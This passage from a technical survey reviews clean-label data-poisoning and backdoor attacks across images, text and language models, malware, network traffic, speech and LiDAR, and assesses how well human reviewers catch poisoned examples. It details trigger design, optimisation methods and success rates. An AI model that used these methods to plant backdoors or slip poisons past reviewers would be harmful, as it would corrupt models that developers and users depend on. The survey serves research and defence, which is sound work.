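| Clean-label physical attack | The training data and photographs of the object | The design | One source class |
| Checkerboard | Only the images to be poisoned | Not required | Any class |

Attacks can also become harder when developers enlarge small datasets with images from an image generator. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label triggers are much less successful when the attacker adds them to generated images. They attribute this to a clean network staying more confident of the true class after the attacker adds the trigger. A theorem they take from earlier work gives a better guarantee for the attack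 when this confidence is lower. This is similar to the idea that poisons should be hard to classify, but stated formally. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the clean network's average confidence was 0.33 on real poisoned images and 0.45 on generated ones. On a dataset of pets, though, it was 0.29 on real images and 0.30 on generated ones, too small a gap to explain much.

Their remedy is to insert the trigger into the internal representation of the generator, a diffusion model, partway through generation. This raised success rates by 46% on average. However, the attacker must control the generating software, which requires much more access than controlling a web page.

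The hardest restriction to get around is that every poison must be a picture of the attacker's target class. Birds are easy to find, but in the 100-class ImageNet test the 520 poisons made up 40% of their class, though only 0.4% of the pool. One contributor is unlikely to supply that large a share of a class.

In face recognition, the need for correct labels limits whom an attacker can impersonate. Dao and colleagues describe an employee who wears special sunglasses so that the system identifies him as the chief executive. With correct labels, the poisons for that attack must be photographs of the chief executive, so the employee has to get altered pictures of someone else into the training data. Zeng and colleagues point out that users can easily alter the photographs they submit of themselves. The altered photographs carry the user's own name, so they teach the system to recognise anyone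 who shows the trigger as that user. An employee could use them to let strangers into the building under his own identity, but not to enter as the chief executive.

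## Text, audio, malware and sensor data

Most of the attacks described so far depend on pixel changes that a person doesn't notice. With other kinds of data, the checker may miss different changes. In text, an attacker can't change a word slightly, because any reader sees the new word. For malware, antivirus software checks the files, so their appearance doesn't matter. The attacker has to work out what the check responds to and what they can change without affecting it.

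### Rewording sentences

A text poison has to keep the meaning that justifies its label, read naturally, and still carry a signal that the model learns. The usual text backdoor met only the last requirement, because the attacker inserted a rare word such as "bb" into a sentence and changed the label. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs neither the rare word nor the wrong label. Despite its title, this is a targeted attack, because it has no trigger and aims at one chosen sentence.

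The method is close to the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular negative film review as positive. They take the 300 positive training sentences nearest to it in the feature space of BERT, a public language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They then reword each sentence x to bring it closer to the target t:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|h(x') - h(t)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x', x) \ge \delta,\quad \mathrm{PPL}(x') \le \epsilon$$

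Here h gives a sentence's features. The first condition keeps the new sentence similar in meaning to the old one, so the label stays correct. The second limits its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, which is high for garbled sentences. The two conditions replace the perturbation budget.

An attacker can change an image in small steps by following a gradient, but a word can't be changed gradually. Trying every combination is impossible, since a 20-word sentence with 60 substitutes per word has more than 10³⁵ versions. Gan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts from many copies of the sentence, each with one word replaced, and is more likely to replace words whose removal would bring the sentence closer to the target. The substitutes are the 60 words with the highest probability in that position according to BERT, excluding antonyms.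 The algorithm then repeatedly combines pairs of copies, taking each word from one or the other. It chooses copies closer to the target more often.

In one poison, replacing "funniest" with "classiest" and "depressing" with "uninspiring" cut the distance to the target from 212 to 102, compared with 157 for the nearest unaltered training sentence. Changing "developing nations" to "developed nations" in a news item reverses part of the meaning, but the label is still correct because it only names the topic. The same swap might fail a check on whether the item is true.

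Gan and colleagues made 300 attempts on each of three datasets. The attack succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on film reviews, 99.0% on offensive language and 92.8% on news topics. About 40 poisoned examples among 6,900 film reviews were enough for nearly 100% success, and annotators agreed with 99% to 100% of the labels they checked. However, Gan and colleagues froze BERT in the victim model, trained only the layers after it, and tuned the learning rate on each dataset to make the attack succeed. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews also fell from 92.3% to 89.7%.

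Each set of reworded poisons works on only one target sentence. Rare-word backdoors with wrong labels work on any input that contains the word, and they succeeded 100% of the time on the same datasets. Gan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit further sentences to resemble the first target, but the attacker would then need control over the inputs, which a targeted attack was supposed to make unnecessary.

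### Writing style as the trigger

A trigger can also be a property of the whole text. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2024) uses attributes of writing style, which might include a fondness for understatement. The attacker adds the attribute to texts already in the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The paper describes three ways to choose an attribute, one of which is to extract it from texts produced by an earlier backdoor attack. In tests with human readers, the extracted styles often had higher success rates than the original attacks, and readers caught fewer of them.

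Using a natural style as the trigger probably still makes the attack weaker. Hardly any clean text contains "bb", so clean examples don't disrupt the link between that word and the attacker's class. Yang and colleagues chose their checkerboard for the same reason. An unremarkable style appears in clean texts of every class, and each text from another class weakens the style's link to the attacker's class. The attacker can choose a more distinctive style or add more poisons, but either makes the attack easier to notice. The comparison with earlier attacks doesn't measure this loss of strength, because it doesn't test the same style with both correct and wrong labels.

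### Malware, where scanners assign the labels

Companies that sell malware detectors train them on tens or hundreds of millions of files, too many to analyse by hand. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that security companies acquire files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload a program, and use the verdicts of the platform's antivirus engines as labels. An attacker can therefore easily get files into the pool but can't control their labels, and Severi and colleagues call the clean-label approach "a de-facto necessity".

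In principle, an attacker could get malware labelled "benign" by uploading a file that the antivirus engines miss. Under EMBER2024's labelling rule, this works only if no product flags the file, and someone who can write such malware has less need to poison a detector. Adding a pattern to harmless programs is much easier. The engines correctly label these programs "benign", which is also the label the attacker wants the detector to give their malware later. The 2008 attack on spam filters also relied on correct labels that suited the attacker.

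Severi and colleagues built such a backdoor for Windows programs, using an older EMBER dataset with 600,000 labelled training files. The detector classifies each file from 2,351 features, which are numbers computed from the file, such as its size and number of sections. The trigger is a set of values for a few of these features, which the attacker chooses with SHAP, a method for estimating how far each feature pushes a verdict towards "malware" or "benign". One strategy picks the most influential features and gives them values that point to neither class. Another starts with the most benign-looking feature and its most typical benign value, discards every file without that value, and repeats the choice on the remaining files. The resulting combination occurs in real harmless programs, so the poisoned files blend in better.

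When the attacker could set any feature, a decision-tree detector trained with 6,000 poisons (1% of the pool, or 2% of the benign files) caught less than 3% of malware that carried an eight-feature trigger and that a clean detector had always caught. With 1,500 poisons, the poisoned detector caught less than half.

A real attacker has to produce a program that runs. Most EMBER features are hashed summaries that an attacker can't set deliberately, and others depend on one another, so Severi and colleagues could safely edit only 17. In one set of runs with those 17 features and 6,000 poisoned examples, the detector caught 56% of marked malware under the strongest strategy and 83% under the strategy designed to blend in. The weakest attacker they tested also had only a fifth of the training data and a surrogate model with a different design from the detector's. That attack lowered detection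 by about 11% with 1% of the pool poisoned and by about 40% with 4%.

They also tested whether the labels would hold by adding the pattern to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and running them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Every harmless program they successfully modified kept its benign label, and neither of two commercial antivirus products changed its verdict on any of them. Only 61% to 66% of the modified malware samples still did their damage, but this matters less to attackers who write their own malware, because they can design it around the pattern.

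The same approach cut detection of marked malware to 21% for PDFs at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and to 43% for Android apps at 2%. Such rates would require many uploads, since 1% of a commercial pool of 10 million files is 100,000 files.

### Network traffic

Network traffic classifiers look for signs such as an infected computer contacting its controller. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that use connection logs, which record ports, durations, and numbers of packets and bytes. The classifier's inputs are totals for each machine over 30 seconds. Attackers can run software that opens more connections, but they can't remove connections made by other software, so they can raise the totals but not lower them.

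The trigger is therefore a burst of extra connections. The attacker finds the eight features that matter most to the classifier and aims for values near the top of their range in malicious traffic, which adding connections can reach. They search their own logs for a real, unbroken run of connections that produces roughly these values. Replaying the run on a machine with normal traffic produces a poisoned example whose true label is "benign", and infected machines later replay the same run.

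The attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against a decision-tree classifier when 0.1% of the pool was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 1% was. It did far worse when the features came from an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct traffic without labels. With those features, a trigger filling 50 of the 100 connections in each example succeeded 7% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 63% at 10%.

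Severi and colleagues measured how much the poisons changed the distribution of values in the logs. The poisoned pool differed less from the clean pool than the ordinary training data differed from the test data. This is weak evidence that the poisons are hard to spot, because 99% of the data in the two pools was the same.

Attacks have higher success rates when they ignore how network traffic works. In *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Zheng and Li turned the traffic data into grey images, with one pixel for each of 784 bytes, and changed each byte in the training examples by up to 30% of its full range, or about 76 levels. Of ten target packets in each class, the retrained models misclassified between 8.3 and 10 on average. An image looks similar after its pixels change by this much, but changing a byte in a packet may produce a different port number or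 an impossible length. Zheng and Li did not test whether the altered packets would still work, so their result is stronger evidence about the classifier than about what someone could send over a network.

### Spoken commands

A person can check a speech label by listening to the recording. In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that turns short recordings into an action, an object and a location, such as "activate", "lights" and "kitchen". They wanted the model to output "deactivate" whenever someone said "activate" and a car horn sounded.

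Following Turner and colleagues, they took recordings of people saying "deactivate" and altered the sound slightly until a surrogate model classified them as "activate". They then added the horn, 20 decibels quieter than the speech. A reviewer hears somebody say "deactivate", which matches the label, possibly with a horn in the background. Reviewers are unlikely to reject a recording because of street noise, although the researchers did not test this with listeners.

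This study is unusual in running wrong and correct labels side by side. They also tried a version that poisons the recordings the surrogate finds hardest to classify, since these are the easiest to push towards the other command. The percentages below refer to the recordings that the attacker could choose from, not the whole pool:

| Share poisoned | Wrong labels | Correct labels, random choice | Correct labels, hardest recordings |
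|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | 80.8% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

The last column makes the attack look more dependable at low poisoning rates than it is. Li Xinyuan and colleagues got their best low-rate result, 99.3%, with 1.5% poisoned. When they repeated that attack with ten random seeds, the average was 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. At 10% poisoned, the average was 93.5% and the results varied much less.

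The horn also has to be reasonably loud. When it was 30 decibels quieter than the speech in both training and use, the attack worked 90.5% of the time. When it was 40 decibels quieter in training, the success rate never exceeded 6%. The attacker's surrogate had the same design as the victim's model and was trained on the clean version of the same data, so an attacker without these advantages would probably do worse.

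### LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor scans its surroundings with a laser and returns a cloud of points. Detectors for self-driving cars draw a box around each object in the cloud and name its class. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) assumes an attacker who can't change the boxes or class names but can put an object in a street where a data-collection vehicle will pass. A company that labels its own recordings still can't control what is in the road.

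To design the object, Parsons and Li started with 250 points in a ball one metre in radius and searched for an arrangement that made a surrogate detector report a car with high confidence. They then added the cluster to a car in 16 of 3,260 training frames, about 0.5%, without changing any label or box. An annotator would find a car in the right place with an odd clump of points on it.

At test time, they put the same cluster on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. The poisoned detector failed to detect the person and reported a car nearby in 63% of the pedestrian cases and 83% of the cyclist cases, an average of 73%. When they repeated the whole attack with a ball of random points, the average was 42%. In nearly all the remaining cases, in both versions of the attack, the detector missed the person without reporting a car nearby.

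This comparison shows that optimising the points helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoning, because both detectors had trained on poisoned frames. Each cluster became a ball of 1,000 points at insertion, far more than the sparse returns from a pedestrian, so even an unpoisoned detector might miss someone inside it.

On a second detector of a different design, with 10% of frames poisoned and a looser definition of success, the optimised cluster succeeded 47.5% of the time on average and the random one 56.5%. The optimised cluster did better, by 25.5% to 8%, only when Parsons and Li counted just the confident detections. These tests were all simulated by adding points to recorded data, and nobody has yet built the object and tested it by driving past it.

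### How the cases compare

| Data | What the checker perceives | What the attacker may change | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, one target (Gan and colleagues) | Meaning and fluency | Words, for near-synonyms | 93–99%, frozen language model |
| Text, style (You and Lowd) | Meaning and fluency | How the whole text is written | Often above earlier attacks |
| Windows malware (Severi and colleagues) | Signatures and behaviour, through scanners | 17 of 2,351 features | 17–44% at a 1% poisoning rate |
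| Network traffic (Severi and colleagues) | Connection logs | Extra connections only | 95% at 1%, or 7% with learned features |
| Speech (Li Xinyuan and colleagues) | The spoken words | Background noise, faint distortion | 1% at 2% of eligible recordings, 97% at 10% |
| LiDAR (Parsons and Li) | An object and its box | Extra points on the object | 73% at 0.5%, or 47.5% on another detector at 10% |

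Only the speech study compares correct and wrong labels with nearly everything else held equal. With correct labels, the attacker mainly needed more poisoned recordings. When these were chosen at random, it took about 10% of the eligible recordings to match what wrong labels achieved with 2%, but choosing them better closed much of that gap. For malware, the need to keep programs working weakened the attack more than correct labels did, and it would also limit an attacker who could set the labels.

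For language models, high success rates with correct labels may come from attackers with far more power than an outsider. Lyu's doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), adds a term to the training loss that makes a model concentrate its attention on the trigger. With this term, several older text attacks reached almost 100% success at every poisoning rate tested, for both correct and wrong labels. But an attacker who can change the loss is already training the model, like the cloud company in the BadNets scenario. The results of Gan and colleagues and of You and Lowd are more relevant to an outsider who can only contribute text.

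## How often human reviewers catch poisoned examples

Attacks with correctly labelled examples assume that the person who checks the data will accept the poisons. Researchers often don't test this assumption. Shafahi and colleagues, for instance, relied on their own impression of frog images with an airplane blended in. Other researchers showed poisons to reviewers, who ranged from catching nearly all of them to doing no better than chance.

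### Choosing a label, confirming one and spotting tampering

A person who checks training data may be choosing a label for an unlabelled picture, confirming the label a picture came with (as the CIFAR-10 students did), or deciding whether somebody has altered a picture, whatever its label.

Saha and colleagues altered a photograph of a deerhound until a network confused it with a coffeepot. A reviewer asked to choose a label would write "deerhound", and one asked to confirm that label would accept it, even if both noticed an odd grain in the fur. Only a reviewer looking for tampering has a reason to report the grain. If a stop sign is labelled "speed limit" and the trigger is a very slight warping of the whole picture, a reviewer asked whether the picture looks natural may well pass it, but one asked to confirm the label would reject it at once.

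The term "clean-label" therefore means that a poison goes undetected when people choose or confirm labels, while "invisible" and "imperceptible" mean that it goes undetected when people look for tampering. A poison can pass one of these checks and fail the other, but papers often use evidence from one to support claims about the other.

### What a routine check catches

ImageNet's builders collected candidate pictures for each class from search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture showed the named object. Several workers voted on each picture. You and Lowd point out that companies such as Scale AI and Appen now sell labelling and data cleaning, even for very large datasets.

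In labelling jobs like ImageNet's, workers only decide whether the label fits the image. A worker who confirms that a picture shows a deerhound usually has no reason to report faint noise in it, and often has nowhere to report it.

Even wrong labels get past reviewers. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller that 3.3% of the labels across ten widely used datasets are wrong, as are 6% of those in ImageNet's validation set. At 3.3%, a pool of 50,000 images would contain 1,650 accidental labelling errors, and fifty mislabelled poisons would add only about 3% to that number.

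The quality of a check also depends on who does it. Liu and colleagues first tried to run a survey on Mechanical Turk, asking whether two pictures looked identical. They paid 50 cents for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Each questionnaire included two pairs that were identical and two that were completely different. The workers called about half of each kind different, as they would have by guessing at random. Liu and colleagues recruited computer science students instead. Taking several votes per picture protects against occasional carelessness, but not against answers that are close to random.

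People can judge images quickly enough to make reviewing a whole training set feasible. The students took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 single images, or 3.3 seconds each. At that speed, one person could look through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in about 46 hours. ImageNet's 1.35 million images would take about 1,240 hours, or 31 working weeks. A company could pay for that much work, but a student probably couldn't.

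### A test with professional reviewers

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people from the labelling industry recognise poisoned examples, to find out whether a developer could use human reviewers to pick a trusted set from a possibly poisoned pool.

The study used 16 attacks. One gave images random wrong labels without changing the pictures. Ten changed both the picture and the label, as BadNets does, with triggers that included patches, blended noise, reflections and slight warping. The other five changed only the picture. These were the hard-to-classify poisons of Turner and colleagues, the hidden-trigger poisons of Saha and colleagues, and three versions of Narcissus.

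For each attack, Zeng and colleagues prepared a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. They recruited 48 reviewers from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set. Each reviewer saw only one set, so that practice on one attack could not affect the results for another. A web page showed each image with its label, and the reviewer judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

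Reviewers did well when the label was wrong and badly when it was right. The last column of the table applies their miss rates to 50 poisons hidden in a pool of 50,000 images:

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisons missed | Survivors out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | about 4 |
| Picture and label | 10 | 10.8% | about 5 |
| Picture only | 5 | over 86% | at least 43 |

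Reviewers also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, which is about 4,560 images in the pool of 50,000. A developer who deleted everything the reviewers flagged would lose 9% of the data to remove 46 mislabelled poisons. About one in every hundred flagged images would be a poison.

A second reviewer could shorten the list of flagged images. If that person checked only those images and made mistakes at the same rates as the first reviewer, but independently, about 42 mislabelled poisons and 416 clean images would remain flagged, few enough for one person to examine closely. In practice, two people probably hesitate over the same blurred pictures, so the second review would help less than this. With poisons that change only the picture and not the label, the same two reviews would leave about one poison among the 416 clean images.

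The reviewers flagged fewer than 14% of the poisoned images and about 9% of the clean ones, so at best they were slightly more suspicious of the poisoned ones. Missing more than 86% of the poisoned images is close to what guessing would achieve, since a reviewer who flagged one image in ten at random would miss 90% of them.

At these rates, a human check does little to protect a trusted set. If 10% of the images have altered pictures and correct labels, and reviewers keep only the images they consider clean, about 9.5% of the remaining set is still poisoned. If the poisons have wrong labels instead, the share drops to about 1%. Even that may be too much, because Zeng and colleagues found that several defences fail when about 1% of the trusted set is poisoned.

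The experiment covers only CIFAR-10, a limit Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, and its tiny images make many details hard to see. The label-only figure represents 275 correct answers out of 300, from three people judging the same 100 poisons. Three of the five picture-only attacks are versions of Narcissus, which four of the six authors had helped to create. The reviewers were also asked to look for altered images in sets where one image in ten was a poison. In a real pool, the share would be far lower and reviewers might not be warned, so they would probably miss more.

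The page also asked about the label and the picture in one question, so the answers don't show whether a reviewer rejected an image because they disagreed with its label or because they suspected the picture.

### Whether the label is still right

Souri and colleagues tested only whether annotators chose the intended labels. They mixed 500 generated pictures, the starting images for their diffusion-made poisons, with 500 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Annotators sorted the pictures into the ten classes without knowing which were generated. They gave the intended label to 96.8% of the generated pictures and 93% of the ordinary ones.

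Reviewers agreed with the labels on generated pictures more often, probably because a classifier had steered each picture towards its class, which tends to produce typical, unambiguous examples. A developer who relabelled this mixture and dropped every picture whose old and new labels differed would lose 7% of the honest images and 3.2% of the attacker's, which would slightly raise the attacker's share of the pool.

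However, annotators in this test saw the pictures before the attacker applied the final changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Those changes are unlikely to make a dog look like something else, but they could make the picture look grainy, and the annotators had no chance to notice that.

If people disagree with about 7% of CIFAR-10 labels anyway, doubts about labels could account for most of the 9.13% of clean images that reviewers flagged in the *META-SIFT* experiment. The same doubts would make them flag some altered pictures too, so the share of picture-only poisons caught because the image looked tampered with may be well below 14%. The comparison is rough, since people who confirm a proposed label usually accept more labels than they would have chosen themselves.

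For text, Gan and colleagues asked three annotators to check the labels of examples drawn from each attack's "poisoned training set". The labels scored 99% to 100% correct for their own attack, 71% to 80% for a backdoor that inserts rare words, and 83% to 93% for one that rewrites sentences into a fixed grammatical structure. Gan and colleagues partly explain their high score by the small number of poisons their attack needs, which makes sense only if the sample included clean examples. With about 40 poisons among 6,900 film reviews, a sample of 100 would contain less than one poison on average, so a score of 100% would be almost no evidence that the poisons were correctly labelled.

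The *META-SIFT* reviewers provide better evidence that finished poisons keep the right label. They saw each altered image beside its label, could reject the image for either reason, and still accepted over 86% of them.

### Whether people notice the change

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers the widest range of attacks. They re-created ten evasion attacks and ten backdoors, and applied each to six image datasets. Only two of the backdoors, including the hidden-trigger attack, use correct labels. Computer science students at three institutions gave 1,526 responses, containing more than 30,000 judgements. The students judged the pictures but not their labels.

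Some students saw the original picture next to the altered one and judged whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean examples from the same dataset, then judged whether single pictures looked benign or suspicious. The rest judged single pictures without seeing any examples first.

| What the students saw | Altered pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
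| Original and altered picture side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Single pictures, with three clean examples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Single pictures only | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Students without any clean examples were the worst at telling altered pictures from clean ones, as the last column shows by subtracting the false alarms. They flagged more of the altered pictures (67.9%, up from 62.2%), but also nearly twice as many clean ones. Liu and colleagues had expected these students to do worst, but took the rise to 67.9% as evidence against that idea.

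The type of change mattered as much as the condition. Students caught about nine in ten pictures with a visible patch under all three conditions. They did much worse with changes spread over the whole picture, though when the trigger was an Instagram filter, students who had the original beside it noticed a difference 98.6% of the time. Those without the original flagged only 33% to 39%, because a filtered photograph looks normal on its own. Slight warping was the hardest to catch. Students who had seen clean examples flagged 17.8% of warped pictures, against 12.5% of untouched ones.

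That warping attack uses wrong labels, so a labelling check could catch it even though the warping is nearly invisible. The *META-SIFT* experiment included the same kind of attack, and reviewers who could see the labels missed only 10.8% of the poisons in that group.

Students often noticed the faint noise that most clean-label attacks on images rely on. Those who had seen clean examples flagged about half of the pictures altered by noise-based evasion attacks, most of which used a budget of 8/255. Backdoors that use noise, including the hidden-trigger attack, need a stronger pattern, which 70% to 80% of the students noticed. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8/255 across the whole picture is already noticeable.

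### One poisoned picture out of five

Detection rates are hard to interpret when some people flag examples more readily than others. One way to avoid this problem is to make everyone pick one example from a group. Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what triggers typically look like, showed them groups of five pictures, and asked them to pick the poisoned one. Four pictures in each group were clean, and the fifth had a trigger inserted with an image generator. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

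Participants judged 200 groups from each dataset and were wrong 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10 pictures, 80.43% on ImageNet pictures and 79.45% on photographs of cars. The average, 80.22%, is almost exactly the error rate expected from guessing. If each participant judged all 200 groups, each dataset's figure is based on 4,000 answers and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the results would have shown if participants could spot the trigger even a few points better than chance.

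However, the experiment tested only one attack and had no group with an easily visible trigger, such as a BadNets square, to check whether participants were trying. Xiang and colleagues argue that flaws in generated images make a trigger harder to identify. Their result therefore applies to an attacker who controls the image generator, and may not extend to one who alters photographs.

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) tested whether readers notice backdoor triggers in text. The attack hides backdoors in small add-on files that adapt a language model. For each trigger, 34 students saw four clean texts and one containing the trigger, and picked the least natural. They did worse than chance when the trigger was the topic of the text. When one particular sentence was the trigger, 33 of the 34 found it, and 15 still did after the attacker smoothed it into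 its context, about twice the 7 expected by chance. Smoothing reduced detection of another sentence trigger to 8 of 34. Each student answered only once per trigger, so a single clumsy text could have changed these figures considerably.

### Reading for poisons

You and Lowd asked readers of poisoned texts about four things separately: whether the label fits, whether the meaning survives, how natural the grammar and style are, and whether the reader detects the poison at all. On film reviews, readers missed these shares of the poisons from four attacks, all with correct labels:

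| How the attacker adds the trigger | Poisons readers missed | Automated similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts "I watch this 3D movie" | 22.1% | 0.939 |
| Rewrites in a fixed grammatical structure | 37.9% | 0.911 |
| Rewrites in the style of a tweet | 54.3% | 0.884 |
| Rewrites with a single stylistic attribute | 64.3% | 0.906 |

The last row shows the attack that You and Lowd propose. It is the hardest to notice, but readers still caught more than a third of its poisons. How much this hurts an attacker depends on how often the same readers flag clean reviews. The last column shows scores from a program that rates how well a paraphrase matches the original. The attack that readers caught most often scored best, presumably because inserting one phrase leaves all the other words in place.

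Gan and colleagues found similarly mixed results in their second test, in which annotators judged which of 40 poisons and 160 clean texts were machine-written. The score, out of 100, averages how well annotators recognised each kind. Flipping a coin for each text would score about 45. Annotators scored 81 to 87 on texts with rare words inserted. On the reworded poisons they scored 51 for offensive language, 57 for film reviews and 68 for news, so they could tell the news poisons in particular from clean text to some extent.

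The smallest study, *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), has the most realistic proportion of poisons. Six PhD students in machine learning searched 100 film-review sentences for any that looked poisoned, without being told how many there were or whether there were any. One sentence was poisoned: "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict." Two of the six found it. All six had read the paper, knew the dataset and had unlimited time. With one poison and six readers, the study can't support an estimate of how often reviewers catch poisons, as *SteganoBackdoor* acknowledges.

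### Why the results conflict

Both large image studies tested the hidden-trigger attack. In one, people noticed less than 14% of the poisons in the group that included this attack, and in the other they noticed 70% to 80%. Several differences in the studies' designs would tend to produce this gap.

In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side condition, 90% of the pairs contained an altered picture, whereas 90% of the pictures in the *META-SIFT* sets were clean. People who keep finding altered pictures learn what to look for and expect more of them, while people who see mostly clean ones get used to answering "clean".

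Reviewers can spot a poisoned image much more easily when they can compare it with the original, as the Instagram filter shows, but few have the original. A developer could sometimes find it, for example when the attacker has altered a photograph from a public dataset. Someone checking new pictures from the web usually has no original to consult.

Detection also depends on the images. Liu and colleagues enlarged the tiny images to four times their size, which makes individual pixels easier to inspect. Students found noise easy to spot on plain backgrounds and harder to spot in the busy photographs of ImageNet. A small patch was also harder to see in a larger image. But students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs under all three conditions. On MNIST-M, a set of digits pasted onto patches of photographs, they flagged 30.3% of the clean images with examples and 48.8%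 without, because these images look altered even when clean. Experiments on small, odd-looking images may therefore understate how well people could detect poisons in ordinary photographs, where a flagged image is more likely to be poisoned.

The near-chance result for pictures and the favourable results for text come from researchers testing their own attacks, who choose the trigger strength, the examples and the rival attacks for comparison. Liu and colleagues tested other people's attacks, with no new one to promote, and found most of them easy to see. *META-SIFT* proposed an automatic substitute for human inspection, so its researchers had an interest in showing that human inspection works poorly. This doesn't show that anyone's numbers are wrong, but a result deserves more weight when the people reporting it gain nothing by it.

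### Which claims of invisibility hold up

The best-supported claim is that clean-label poisons keep the right label. It holds for CIFAR-10 images, where reviewers who were shown the labels accepted most of the altered images. It is very likely true for larger photographs too, since a change of 8 or 16 levels per pixel does not make a deerhound look like another animal.

Reviewers overlook correctly labelled poisons when the pictures are small and most of the set is clean, even if they are professionals who know that something may be wrong. But they catch visible patches whether or not the label is correct. In text, the newer attacks are harder to notice than the older ones, but readers still catch a good share of the poisons.

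Staying within a perturbation budget or scoring well on image similarity is much weaker evidence that a change is imperceptible. Liu and colleagues compared 24 such measures with what the students noticed. When students saw the original beside the altered picture, 11 measures predicted fairly well which attacks they would catch. Without the original, no measure was a strong predictor across all attacks, although several still worked among noise-based attacks.

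This weakens papers that rely on the scores, such as *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which attacks vision transformers with correctly labelled poisons. It supports its claim that the poisons escape human inspection with sample pictures and four similarity scores, all calculated against the original image. Across all the attacks in the survey, the correlation between those types of score and what students noticed when they were not shown the original was between 0.14 and 0.64 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match.

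Nearly all the reviewers in these studies knew to look for tampering. None of the researchers put finished poisons into an ordinary labelling job to see whether annotators would report them. Most annotators work without a warning, and would probably report fewer poisons than these reviewers did.

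## Training data labelled by nobody, or by the attacker

In Zeng and colleagues' test, professional reviewers missed most of the correctly labelled poisons but caught about nine in ten of the mislabelled ones. Many large training pools get less checking than that. Their builders copy captions from web pages, let the model guess the labels, or train on raw text that has no separate labels. An attacker who can add data to such a pool has much less need for faint pixel changes and surrogate models.

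### Labels that the model guesses

In semi-supervised learning, a developer labels a small number of examples and adds many more without labels. The best methods train on the labelled examples first, then use the half-trained model to guess labels for the rest. When the model is confident about a guess, the training algorithm treats the guess as a human label. One such method, FixMatch, misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, although researchers usually give these methods just 40 or 250 labelled images.

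Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked the unlabelled part. Suppose the attacker wants a certain airplane x* to come out as a frog, and knows one frog photograph x′ in the labelled set. They add a series of blends of the two pictures, all without labels:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

The blended images run from the frog at α = 0 to the airplane at α = 1. The model learns the labelled frog early, predicts "frog" for the blend next to it, trains on that prediction, and becomes confident about the next blend. In one run, it recognised the first image after about ten epochs and classified the airplane as a frog by about epoch 80.

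The best of eleven ways to space the blends put them three times as densely near the frog as near the airplane. With 50 blends, a pixel that is 150 levels brighter in the airplane image than in the frog image changes by about 2 levels between neighbouring blends near the frog and by about 6 near the airplane.

With 50 poisoned images, 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set, the attack succeeded against FixMatch in seven of eight trials. Across three datasets and the three most accurate methods, the average success rate was 67% with 0.1% of the images poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Each setting had only eight trials. In an experiment with 1,600 models and shortened training, the attack succeeded 51% of the time, ranging from 25% when the target label was "horse" to 85% for labels such as "bird".

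Carlini contrasts the 0.1% of unlabelled data that his attack poisons with the 1% that clean-label attacks on labelled data needed at the time. The gap has since narrowed. Souri and colleagues reached a 70% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 50 generated, correctly labelled images. Their attack needs a surrogate network and a diffusion model, while Carlini's attacker only has to average pixels. Carlini's attacker does need to know one labelled image. Without one, about half the attacks produced the intended label when 1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and the rest produced a different wrong label.

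The last image in the series is the target itself, so the attack is nearly the same as the mislabelled-target attack that Shafahi and colleagues dismissed as too easy, except that here the model assigns the wrong label.

The attack succeeded more often against more accurate training methods. It rarely worked on four older methods, which reached at most about 60% accuracy, and it succeeded less often against the newer methods when Carlini stopped their training early to lower their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labelled examples from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's success rate from five in eight to one or two in eight for two of the methods, but made no difference for FixMatch.

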